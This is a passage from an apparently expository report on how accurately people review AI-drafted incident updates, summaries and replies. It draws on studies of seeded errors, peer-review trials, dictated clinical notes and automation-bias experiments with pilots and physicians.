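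Google (2024) reported a more favourable result a year earlier. Its security teams rated 50 human-written and 50 AI-written summaries without knowing which were which. They rated the AI summaries 10% higher, and Google reported that these covered all the key points. But Google doesn't say whether the raters first read the incident records, as the analysts in the later study did. Without the records, raters can judge whether a summary is clear and appears complete, but they can't check whether it is true.

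Google reports that during development, with earlier prompts, its model had trouble keeping to the latest updates and sometimes drew conclusions from hypotheses. When a record was very short, the model invented most of the summary. Google solved this by not calling the model for records of fewer than 200 tokens, a stricter limit than ServiceNow's 50-word minimum.

*Assess and Summarize* (2023), an early Microsoft paper, describes Oasis, a system that gathers related alerts and writes a summary of an outage. Of 54 engineers responsible for past outages, 32 ranked its strongest version first among five machine-written summaries. The five included one by the much older GPT-2 and one made by joining the alerts together. The engineers also saw a summary written by a colleague but didn't rank it, so the result doesn't show whether Oasis's summaries were as good as a person's.

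All of these models are now old. *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) provides the newest evidence, from tests of 14 models on 90 incidents. Each model wrote reports from logs averaging 56,000 entries. The best models reconstructed the overall incident well, but were weaker at describing in detail how it developed and at supporting their claims with evidence. If the same holds for chat records, a reviewer using a current model should expect the main story to be right more often, and the remaining errors to be in the sequence of events and the reasons given for conclusions.

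That inference is tentative because the researchers had AI generate the logs and the reference reports from public accounts of real incidents, and another model scored the results. Logs also don't contain disagreements between engineers about the cause.

### How people's summaries compare

People make mistakes in summaries too, so an AI error rate means little without a human one. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven British primary care doctors wrote 70 simulated patient records. GPT-4 and one of the doctors each summarised every record in about 100 words, and three other doctors rated both versions against the record. They found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the doctors'. The AI summaries were less likely to omit something important but contained far more unnecessary detail. Overall, the doctors'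 summaries scored slightly higher, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00.

The raters weren't told who had written a summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI may have affected the ratings. The simulated records were also probably tidier than real ones.

At Google, people had a much clearer advantage on accuracy. In the study by Kramer and colleagues, analysts criticised the facts in human summaries in 4% of comparisons and the facts in AI summaries in 42%. The advantage may have been clearer than among the British doctors because Google's analysts had usually investigated the incident themselves, whereas the doctors were summarising a record that someone else had put together, which took them a median of seven minutes to read. A responder who has worked on an incident from the start is in a similar position to Google's analysts. An agent who has just inherited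 a long ticket is more like the doctors, and an AI summary may be no less accurate than the one the agent would write.

Even at Google, human-written summaries were no more complete than the model's. In 41% of comparisons, analysts praised the AI summary for including details, many of which were missing from the human one. For example, one analyst's summary didn't mention how the attacker had got in or that they had created several accounts. This fits the incident.io finding that people rarely updated summaries during an incident. Someone who knows a case well may not notice that they have left out something readers need.

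Kramer and colleagues also had analysts edit the AI summaries. Two other analysts preferred the edited versions to the original human summaries in 77% of cases. This may be partly because the editors were taking part in a study, while the original writers had other incidents waiting. Still, a person who corrects the facts in a detailed AI draft can produce a better summary than a person working alone, provided they find the errors.

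### What a reviewer needs to find each error

Readers can spot a few errors from the draft alone. It may say that an outage ended before it began, or that a problem is fixed for everyone while listing customers who are still affected. It may also omit the time of the next update when the team's template requires it. Most errors can't be found this way. For example, a reader can't tell from the sentence "We have emailed customers" whether anyone has sent the email.

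To check most distortions, the reviewer needs only a small part of the source record. For example, they can check the claim that all card payments failed by finding the message that gives the percentage that failed. A fabrication takes longer to check because no single message disproves it. The reviewer has to search the whole channel before concluding that nobody mentioned an email, and may give up early and assume they missed the mention.

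Omissions take the most work to detect. If a draft leaves out a problem with refunds, for example, nothing in the text points to the gap. A reviewer who doesn't already know about the problem has to read the entire record and decide whether the reader needs each message, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Kahl and colleagues also consider missing information harder to detect than fabrications in medical summaries.

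A reviewer can't find every error by checking the record, as the Cloudflare outage showed. *Assess and Summarize* describes another outage, in which Oasis didn't report that a system for Microsoft's partners was affected. The only clue was the beginning of a web address. An experienced engineer knew which system it referred to, but the model didn't identify it. Similarly, the channel contains only Tom's statement that he switched the database, so the reviewer has to look at the database or ask someone who has.

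A summary may also include a cause that the model inferred itself. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests models on predicting why an incident happened from an early description, after removing any sentences that give the cause away. Such predictions can help engineers decide where to look, but in a draft, a predicted cause that no one has mentioned is a fabrication, even if it later turns out to be correct. Until someone investigates, the reviewer can only remove it or label it as a guess.

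The errors a reviewer can find in a draft depend on what they know about the incident. An engineer who has been on the call since 14:02 may know that the switch failed and that nobody has contacted customers. A communications lead who joins at 14:15 has only the channel messages, which are also the model's only source.

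## How accurately people check summaries and drafts

Measuring how accurately people check drafts requires knowing which drafts are wrong. The logs of a live tool rarely contain this information, since they record only what reviewers clicked. Researchers therefore give people text with deliberately added mistakes, called seeded errors, and count how many of these errors they find.

### What to count

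A reviewer can make a mistake by approving a wrong draft or rejecting a correct one. The detection rate is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer identifies as wrong. The miss rate is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer approves, so the two rates add up to 100%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer rejects. Overall accuracy is the share of all drafts that the reviewer judges correctly.

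When most drafts are correct, accuracy depends mainly on how the reviewer treats the correct ones. Suppose a service desk puts 100 AI-written replies up for approval, and 10 of them are wrong. Three invented reviewers might handle them like this:

| Reviewer | Wrong replies caught (of 10) | Correct replies rejected (of 90) | Accuracy | Wrong replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 90% | 10 |
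| Lenient | 3 | 2 | 91% | 7 |
| Strict | 8 | 12 | 86% | 2 |

The strict reviewer has the lowest accuracy, below even someone who approves every reply without reading it. The lenient reviewer's 91% would look respectable in a product evaluation, although seven of the ten wrong replies reach customers. If errors were rarer, a careless reviewer would score even higher. With only two wrong replies in a hundred, approving everything would give an accuracy of 98%.

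For each of the strict reviewer's twelve false rejections, an agent rewrites a good reply while a customer waits. During an outage, a late update can do more harm than one with a small mistake. A team can weigh these delays against missed errors only if it knows both the miss rate and the false rejection rate. It can't work out either from the acceptance rate, because a reviewer who accepts 95 of the 100 replies may have rejected five wrong ones or five correct ones.

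### Three ways to check an AI's answer

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, ran an experiment that is fairly close to an approval step. They recruited 162 members of the public in the United States through Prolific, a paid-study website. Each participant judged 15 AI-written answers about three articles for general readers on threatened animals. The five answers per article covered where the study took place, what digital technology it used, what threatens the animal, the main finding and the article's recommendation.

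The model's original answers were all accurate, so the researchers created wrong ones. They asked for answers that were "plausible but incorrect", and one researcher then edited these to match the correct ones in format and detail. On average, 30% of the answers a participant saw were wrong. One article described a Scottish project that protected the capercaillie, a large grouse, by feeding its predators. One wrong answer placed the project in Alberta, Canada, and another replaced motion-activated cameras with drones. The article's main finding was that predators raided 22% of nests instead of 53%, but the false version gave it as a 35% rise in breeding success.

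Participants checked the answers against one of three sources, with 54 people in each group. One group could open and search the full article, which the other two could not. Another had the three paragraphs that a standard search method ranked as closest in wording to the answer. The last group had an explanation written by a model.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
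| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Acceptance rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Judged by accuracy, the AI explanation seems worthwhile. It cut the time per correct judgment by almost half, and the five-point difference in accuracy between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Participants in all three groups were about equally confident in their judgments, at 4.1 or 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

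However, only 70% of the answers were correct, but the group with AI explanations accepted 86.5%, so it must have accepted many wrong ones.

### How many wrong answers got through

The two calculated rows in the table come from the published averages and are not figures that Irons and colleagues state. Let *m* be the share of wrong answers that people accepted, and *c* the share of correct answers that they accepted. With 70% of the answers correct:

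acceptance = 0.7*c* + 0.3*m*

accuracy = 0.7*c* + 0.3(1 − *m*)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *c*, the unknown share of correct answers accepted:

acceptance − accuracy = 0.6*m* − 0.3

For the group with AI explanations, the left side is 0.865 − 0.808, or 0.057, which makes *m* about 0.60. The same steps give 0.26 for the full article and 0.19 for the passages. So people who relied on an AI explanation accepted roughly three in five wrong answers, more than twice the share accepted by people with the full article.

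This assumes that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in every group, whereas the researchers set that share only on average. The assumption hardly affects the result for AI explanations, where the miss rate would still be between 58% and 61% if 25% or 35% of the answers had been wrong. Whenever people's acceptance rate is higher than their accuracy in judging the answers, they must have accepted more than half of the wrong ones, however many there were. For the full article, the same change would give a miss rate between 22% and 30%.

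Irons and colleagues also tested the differences between groups on the wrong answers alone, and the results are consistent with the calculation. The group with AI explanations scored 1.18 standard deviations below the group with the article and 1.78 below the group with passages. (A misprint in the paper misnames the passage group in this comparison.) If the calculated gaps of 33 and 40 percentage points are right, individual detection rates had a standard deviation of about 23 to 28 points, which is plausible when each person sees only four or five wrong answers. With that much variation, the difference between 26% and 19% could easily be chance.

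Before checking, 30% of the answers were wrong. Among the answers that people accepted, the calculated error rates were about 11% in the article group, 9% in the passage group and 21% in the explanation group. The passage group had the lowest rate, but it also rejected about one correct answer in six. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred to reject an answer when the three paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it.

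The 60% probably reflects the study's design as well as the participants' judgment. The researchers had prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. It sometimes explained why an answer was wrong anyway, but it must often have argued for a false one. Participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, and they couldn't open the article to check for themselves. They rated their trust in the AI that had written the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the article group.

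The miss rate for the article group is therefore a better guide to what people overlook when they have the whole source. The researchers discarded a participant's judgments on an article if the participant never opened it or finished in under 30 seconds, and they replaced anyone who did this for two or more articles. The rate therefore doesn't cover reviewers who approve a draft without opening the source record, as some do in a real approval step.

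### Lists and summaries

Irons and colleagues then split the answers into simple facts (the location and the technology) and lists or summaries (the threats, main finding and recommendations). The kind of help people had made no detectable difference to their accuracy on the simple facts. On the lists and summaries, accuracy was lower overall, and people with the article were clearly more accurate than people with an AI explanation. The difference in acceptance was even larger, at 1.46 standard deviations. Accuracy was also lower with the three passages than with the article, but that difference could be due to chance.

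The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and it needs to be replicated. But the result makes sense, and it matters here because most incident drafts are more like the summaries than the simple facts. A person can check a location against one sentence of the article, but checking a summary may require sentences from several places, and three paragraphs may not include them all. Participants were less confident about the lists and summaries, so they evidently noticed that these were harder, but the explanation group still accepted more.

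The more errors a draft contains, the more likely a reviewer is to miss at least one. Suppose an update contains three wrong statements, and a reviewer with the full record misses 26% of such statements, independently of each other. The reviewer has a 98% chance of noticing at least one, but only about a 40% chance of finding all three. This is a strong argument for rejecting a bad draft rather than repairing it. A reviewer who corrects the wrong percentage and posts the update may think the check has worked, even though the claim about the emails to customers is still in it.

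At 46 seconds per statement, checking an update with three claims takes a little over two minutes, which a communications lead can probably spare, but checking a post-incident report with 60 statements takes 46 minutes. Reviewers may get faster as they learn the record, but an incident channel with thousands of messages is much harder to search than a short article.

Irons and colleagues point out that their participants had no stake in the answers beyond the task itself. Professionals who know the material and need it to be right might be less willing to accept an AI's explanation. People using real tools can often combine several kinds of help, which the experiment didn't allow. The researchers also tested only explanations that took a side, and they think giving the case for and against each answer might mislead people less. The participants also didn't have to find omissions, because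 every error was in an answer they had to mark as right or wrong.

### Scientific reviewers and planted errors

Experts can miss even more than the CSIRO participants, who were amateurs. Medical journals ask researchers to review papers before publication, and some journals have tested these reviewers by deliberately adding errors to papers.

In a trial summarised in Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on a median of two of the eight, and nobody commented on more than five. It made no measurable difference whether reviewers had to sign their reports, saw the authors' names or knew that they were in a study.

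*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal. Each reviewer was asked to assess three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 29% to 33% of them. Some reviewers received training after the first paper, either face to face or with a self-taught package, but it had only a slight effect.

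Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which reviews the evidence up to April 2022, comes to a similar conclusion. On average, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane has low confidence in this result because it comes from a single trial of 418 reviewers. That trial is probably the BMJ's own, in which case the review doesn't independently confirm the BMJ's findings.

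These trials counted only the errors that reviewers wrote about, and some reviewers who found a fatal flaw may have rejected the paper without mentioning the rest. That can't be the main reason for the low numbers, though, because in the BMJ trial the reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did. The error that reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a basic flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who were prepared to let the paper through.

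Still, reviewing a scientific paper differs from checking a draft incident update. The planted errors were weaknesses in a study's design, which reviewers had to recognise from general knowledge because they had no source record to compare the paper with. Their task was closer to that of a senior engineer who reads a post-incident report and judges whether the evidence supports the stated cause. A detection rate of about a third is concerning for that kind of review, but it probably underestimates how many errors a communications lead would catch when checking times and percentages against the incident channel.

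Asking reviewers specific questions also changes the task. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test with 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. After an online training module, they used a tool that asked about nine aspects of how a paper reported its trial. They judged an average of 6.39 of the nine correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual review process. These scores give credit for recognising that an item is in order as well as for finding a fault, so the beginners' 71% can't be compared directly with the BMJ reviewers' 30% detection rate.

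### A success with dictated notes

Some reviewers find nearly all the errors. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a discussion of AI-written drafts, a reader could easily mistake this for the effect of a doctor checking a language model's summary.

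*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that physicians at two American healthcare organisations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software, an earlier technology than today's AI writing tools, turned each recording into text. A professional medical transcriptionist corrected the text before the physician reviewed and signed it, so physicians did only part of the checking. The researchers compared every version with a careful transcript of their own. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note, and so affect the patient's care.

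| Version of the note | Notes with a significant error | Significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| From the software | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the physician | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91%. Correcting such text is their job, and they had time to do it. Half of the notes took more than an hour to come back, although that includes any time the notes spent waiting. Many of the errors were also obvious. For example, when a physician said "follow up in 3 to 5 days", the software typed "neck veins are evaluated". Language models rarely make mistakes that look so out of place.

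Other errors in the dictated notes were harder to notice. The software changed a patient's age from 17 to 70, and in another note it inserted the word "no" before a blockage that the physician had observed. One error survived review by both the transcriptionist and the physician. The physician had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed, but the software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", leaving a sentence that still read normally.

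The physician's review is the part of the process most like an approval step, because someone who knows the case has to sign a text that looks finished. After this review, 21 of the 41 significant errors remained. The physicians had seen the patients and dictated the notes themselves, so few reviewers could be better informed. However, the transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors, and physicians would probably have corrected a larger share of the mistakes in the software's raw text. Some physicians may also have forgotten details, because the median delay before signing was almost a day.

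The 7.8% figure therefore supports a process with two different reviewers, one of whom specializes in finding errors. A service desk where an agent glances at each reply before sending it has only the second half of that process.

Physicians can also find well-hidden mistakes in AI summaries when they go back to the record. In Shemtob and colleagues' comparison of summaries by GPT-4 and by British doctors, one AI summary correctly stated that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication, but gave worsening diabetes as the reason, which was plausible but false. A doctor rating the summary reread the record and found that the patient had simply tolerated the lower dose well and that nobody had repeated the blood test yet.

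### When reviewers disagree

People who count errors for researchers also miss some. To test consistency, Zhou and colleagues had two annotators, a computational linguist and a medical student, mark errors in the same 33 notes. Together they marked 329 errors, but only 171 of these were marked by both. Most of the 158 errors that only one annotator marked were small changes to ordinary words, but 32 involved clinical information.

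Zhou and colleagues report that each annotator missed about 22% of the errors the other had marked. That is hard to reconcile with their counts, which imply a figure nearer a third if both annotators marked similar numbers. The annotators missed these errors even though they had a reference transcript and their only task was to find errors. The studies of AI summaries in the previous section relied on the same kind of human checking, so some of their error rates are probably too low.

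If two reviewers each independently miss a third of the errors, they will both miss only about one error in nine. The benefit is likely to be smaller in practice, because an error that seems plausible to one person usually seems plausible to another, and two engineers who believe the same wrong theory will both approve a draft that repeats it.

Reviewers also disagree about what needs correcting. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey of British family doctors, asked 141 users of AI note-taking software how they handled its drafts. Forty-one per cent said they corrected nearly all of them, while 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. This wide range suggests that some of these doctors let through text that others would change, though their products and patients differ and they may not remember accurately what they do.

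Doctors who edit more don't necessarily find more errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians who rewrote long paragraphs as lists, moved a patient's surgical history under another heading and cut repeated text. They also changed names, doses and details of tests.

Approval decisions vary even when reviewers have time and expertise. In another study in the Peer Review Congress collection, Callaham and Waeckerle compared 2,220 reviews for a medical journal with the editors' decisions. The reviewer's recommendation matched the decision 49% of the time. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some mismatches weren't errors, because editors consider several reviews and may turn down a sound paper that doesn't suit the journal. The editors' ratings of review quality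 also depended more on the reviewer than on the paper. On a service desk, the share of errors that reviewers miss may likewise depend a good deal on who is on shift.

### From these reviewers to responders and agents

None of these studies measured how many errors on-call engineers, security analysts or service-desk agents find in AI drafts. Kramer and colleagues came close when they had Google's security analysts edit AI summaries. Other analysts preferred the edited versions, but that doesn't show how many errors the editors missed. The section on what helps reviewers covers Microsoft's research on people checking the recorded steps of AI agents. The figures above are a starting point for estimating how well people check incident drafts and ticket replies, but there are reasons to adjust them both up and down.

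Expertise should help people catch some errors. Irons and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics so that participants would have to rely on the information they were given. A database engineer can recognise without searching the channel that a failover wouldn't produce the symptoms in the draft, but would still have to check whether a colleague has emailed customers. The BMJ's reviewers were experts in their fields but still missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

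Involvement in the incident may matter more. Someone who has been on the call from the start can compare the draft with what they remember, which is one of the few ways to notice an omission without rereading everything. But they could also be too quick to approve a draft that matches their own mistaken view of the cause. An agent who has just taken over a ticket has no such memory. They are in much the same position as the CSIRO participants, but with a longer and less orderly text to search.

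Time pressure almost certainly makes people check less accurately. The CSIRO participants who had the article spent 46 seconds on each answer and had no other task, although paid online participants have their own reasons to hurry. A responder who approves an update while payments are failing may spend less time than that on the entire draft. A service-desk agent with a queue of tickets is also under pressure to hurry, all day.

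Errors are also likely to be rarer than in the experiment, at least as a share of statements rather than of whole drafts. Suppose 1,000 statements come up for approval and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer with the same rates as the CSIRO group that had the full article would catch 37 of the wrong statements and approve the other 13, but would also reject 87 of the 950 correct ones. About 70% of the reviewer's rejections would then be mistaken, compared with fewer than a quarter for that group in the experiment. Colleagues who handled the rejections would find most of them unfounded, and the reviewer might reasonably start to reject fewer statements. The false rejection rate would then fall and overall accuracy would probably improve, but more of the 50 wrong statements would be approved.

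## Automation bias when approving a draft

A reviewer may have the source record open, know the case well and still approve a wrong draft. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount or not look for information that contradicts it. The term comes from the 1990s, when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of highly automated aircraft. They used it for the errors people make when they rely on an automated cue instead of looking for information and thinking it through.

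Research on automation bias distinguishes commission errors from omission errors. A person makes a commission error by acting on a system's wrong advice, for example by approving an update that blames a database failover nobody has confirmed. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem that the system didn't flag. An omission in a draft is a gap in the text, but it can lead to an omission error by the reviewer. For example, if a draft leaves out stuck refunds, the reviewer may not notice because nothing on the screen mentions them.

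### Experiments in simulated cockpits

*Automation*, Skitka's report on five experiments for NASA, describes a test with 80 students at a simplified flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

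Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six instructions that the map or gauges contradicted.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

In one study, students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce. Students without it missed 3% of the same events, so the events weren't hard to see. Almost a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Students with the aid still did better overall because it was usually right. A team that looks only at average performance could therefore miss these errors.

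The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94% of events, but on average they estimated 81%.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested three remedies on 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" added to every instruction from the aid affected either type of error. Training helped only when it explained the two types of error and how to avoid them. Students with this training followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could check. Students told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a clear improvement. No version of the training reduced omission errors.

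*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explained such results in terms of attention. People with several tasks pay less attention to one that a machine seems to be handling, and more to the others. While the machine is right, this does no harm, so they learn to look even less. They then miss an event because they weren't watching a gauge. They may also look at the gauge without taking in what it shows, and follow a wrong instruction despite having "checked". The paper concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals.

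If they are right, a responder who approves updates while repairing the fault should be more vulnerable than a communications lead with no other task. The evidence on whether time pressure has a similar effect is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, whether or not they were under time pressure, but their estimates were less accurate when they had to hurry. The 7% understates the risk from wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right.

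A cockpit gauge is much easier to check than a draft. The students had to glance at another part of the screen, while a reviewer may have to read a hundred messages. But reviewers don't have to respond within ten seconds, as the students did, and most reviewers don't have to steer at the same time. The experiments show that people defer to a machine even when checking is easy, but the error rates from those experiments don't apply to drafts.

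### One approval, step by step

Suppose the payment company's communications lead joins the incident channel at 14:15 and finds a draft: "A database failover caused 4% of European card payments to fail. We have switched back to the main database and informed affected customers." In the channel, the failover is only Priya's guess, payments are still failing after Tom's switch, refunds are stuck, and nobody has mentioned informing customers. The lead scrolls through the messages for half a minute and approves the draft. Several things could explain the approval, and some have much better evidence than others.

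The lead read the draft first, so they already had its story in mind when they read the channel. Tom's message about switching databases would then seem to confirm the failover, when it only shows that Tom acted on Priya's guess. There is some experimental evidence for this kind of influence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a chatbot helped people write, and its suggestions changed both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions. The pilots that Mosier and colleagues tested also tended to "remember" seeing cues they had expected but that never appeared. A reviewer could similarly come to believe that someone in the channel had mentioned an email to customers.

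It is less clear that seeing the draft later would help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first but still sometimes abandoned correct ones.

The draft is also well written, with no hesitations or spelling mistakes, and reads as though its writer understood the incident. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite experiments in which people trusted fluent, well-structured answers more, whether or not they were accurate. Those experiments concern how people rate an answer, which may differ from what a professional does with it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning,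 calls it plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. It remains a reasonable guess that fluent drafts have this effect on the communications lead.

Approving the draft takes one click, whereas checking whether anyone has informed customers means asking the support team and waiting for a reply. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and also when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The experiment varied the effort of correcting an error, so some participants may have noticed an error and left it in. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer more as an answer becomes harder to check.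 The lead approving the draft may not check whether customers were emailed, or may doubt the sentence saying they were but leave it in because rewriting the update would delay it.

If the last ten draft updates needed no changes, the lead has little reason to expect a problem with this one. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that was designed around this idea. Twenty-seven radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

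| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are some of the largest effects in this literature, but it is unclear how much the ten correct suggestions contributed, because every radiologist saw them. Measuring that would require a comparison with radiologists who met an error at the start. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that people's first experiences with a system strongly influence how they use it later. Good drafts therefore probably lower suspicion, although nobody seems to have measured this for incident updates.

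The lead may assume that the engineers would have objected if the draft were wrong, while the engineers assume that checking it is the lead's job. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. In Skitka's simulator, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map also followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66 (1 is a perfect match). Pairs did no better than individuals. They may have relied on each other, but the second student also had multiplication problems to solve and may have been too busy.

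Calling all of this "over-reliance" can be misleading. Alberdi (2009) makes this objection about alerting systems, which draw a person's attention to possible problems. The term implies that people trust the machine too much and that training can correct their attitude, but some of their errors have other causes. A communications lead who has never heard about the refunds may be suspicious of the draft and still have no reason to look for them. Someone who believes the support team has already checked the update is relying too much on colleagues.

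### When a language model gives professionals wrong advice

Doctors have taken part in several trials of this kind. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one from Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

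These physicians scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no planted errors. Their preferred diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. Both measures cover all six cases, although only three had wrong recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the difference on the cases with planted errors must have been about 28 points.

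The trial did not include physicians working without AI, so part of the difference may be because good advice helped one group, rather than because bad advice harmed the other. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a group without advice. Correct AI advice made a right decision much more likely, and wrong advice made people less accurate than no advice. *AI Consilium* cites another randomised experiment, in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

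Physicians who took the course in Pakistan were evidently still susceptible to automation bias, but the trial doesn't show whether they would have done worse without the course. Reviewers at a software company may know more about language models than these physicians, but that knowledge alone is unlikely to protect them.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians, most of them experienced dermatologists, to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with the AI than without it.

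The average combines two kinds of mistake. Physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where they were wrong at first and the AI was right. They gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. In these decisions, they therefore rejected about a third of the good advice and followed about a third of the bad. Chanda and colleagues don't consider this indiscriminate automation bias, because physicians who deferred to everything would have accepted nearly all of the advice, good or bad.

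When physicians thought at least one source supported a wrong answer from the AI, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they thought no source did, they abandoned it in only 2 of 25. This doesn't prove that the sources changed their minds, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. But it suggests a risk for reviewers who check a draft against the record. If they open the message linked to the claim "a database failover caused the failures" and see that Priya mentioned a failover, they may feel they have verified the claim, even though the message supports only a suspicion.

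The physicians in this study also had an advantage over most reviewers because they had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. A communications lead who opens a finished draft usually hasn't written down what the update should contain, so they have no answer of their own to defend.

Other trials found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined tissue samples with and without an AI system. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, about a tenth, the pathologist adopted the wrong prediction in a way that met the researchers' strict definition of harm. This rate is far below those for mammograms, perhaps partly because the definition was strict and partly because the pathologists could judge the tissue for themselves. The system also classified images instead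 of writing text, so the result is weak evidence of how fluent language affects people.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another randomised trial, tested whether doctors had copied a language model's assessments in real consultations. A statistical test could barely distinguish their notes from those of colleagues who worked without the chatbot. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a comparison of many notes could easily miss an occasional wrong detail. The doctors also wrote these notes themselves instead of approving finished ones.

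### Doubting, checking and relying

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on AI systems that advise on an organisation's behalf, such as customer service chatbots and assistants for employees. It separates three things that studies often mix up: scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking the answer against another source) and reliance (letting the answer affect a decision).

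At an approval step, a reviewer can doubt a claim, check it or reject the draft without doing the other two. The communications lead may doubt the draft's claim that customers have been informed but not check it. Or the lead may search the channel for "email", find a message about a different incident and be satisfied. The lead may also reject the whole draft because it sounds too cheerful, without having identified the false sentence. A log would record only this last case as a rejection, even though the lead checked nothing.

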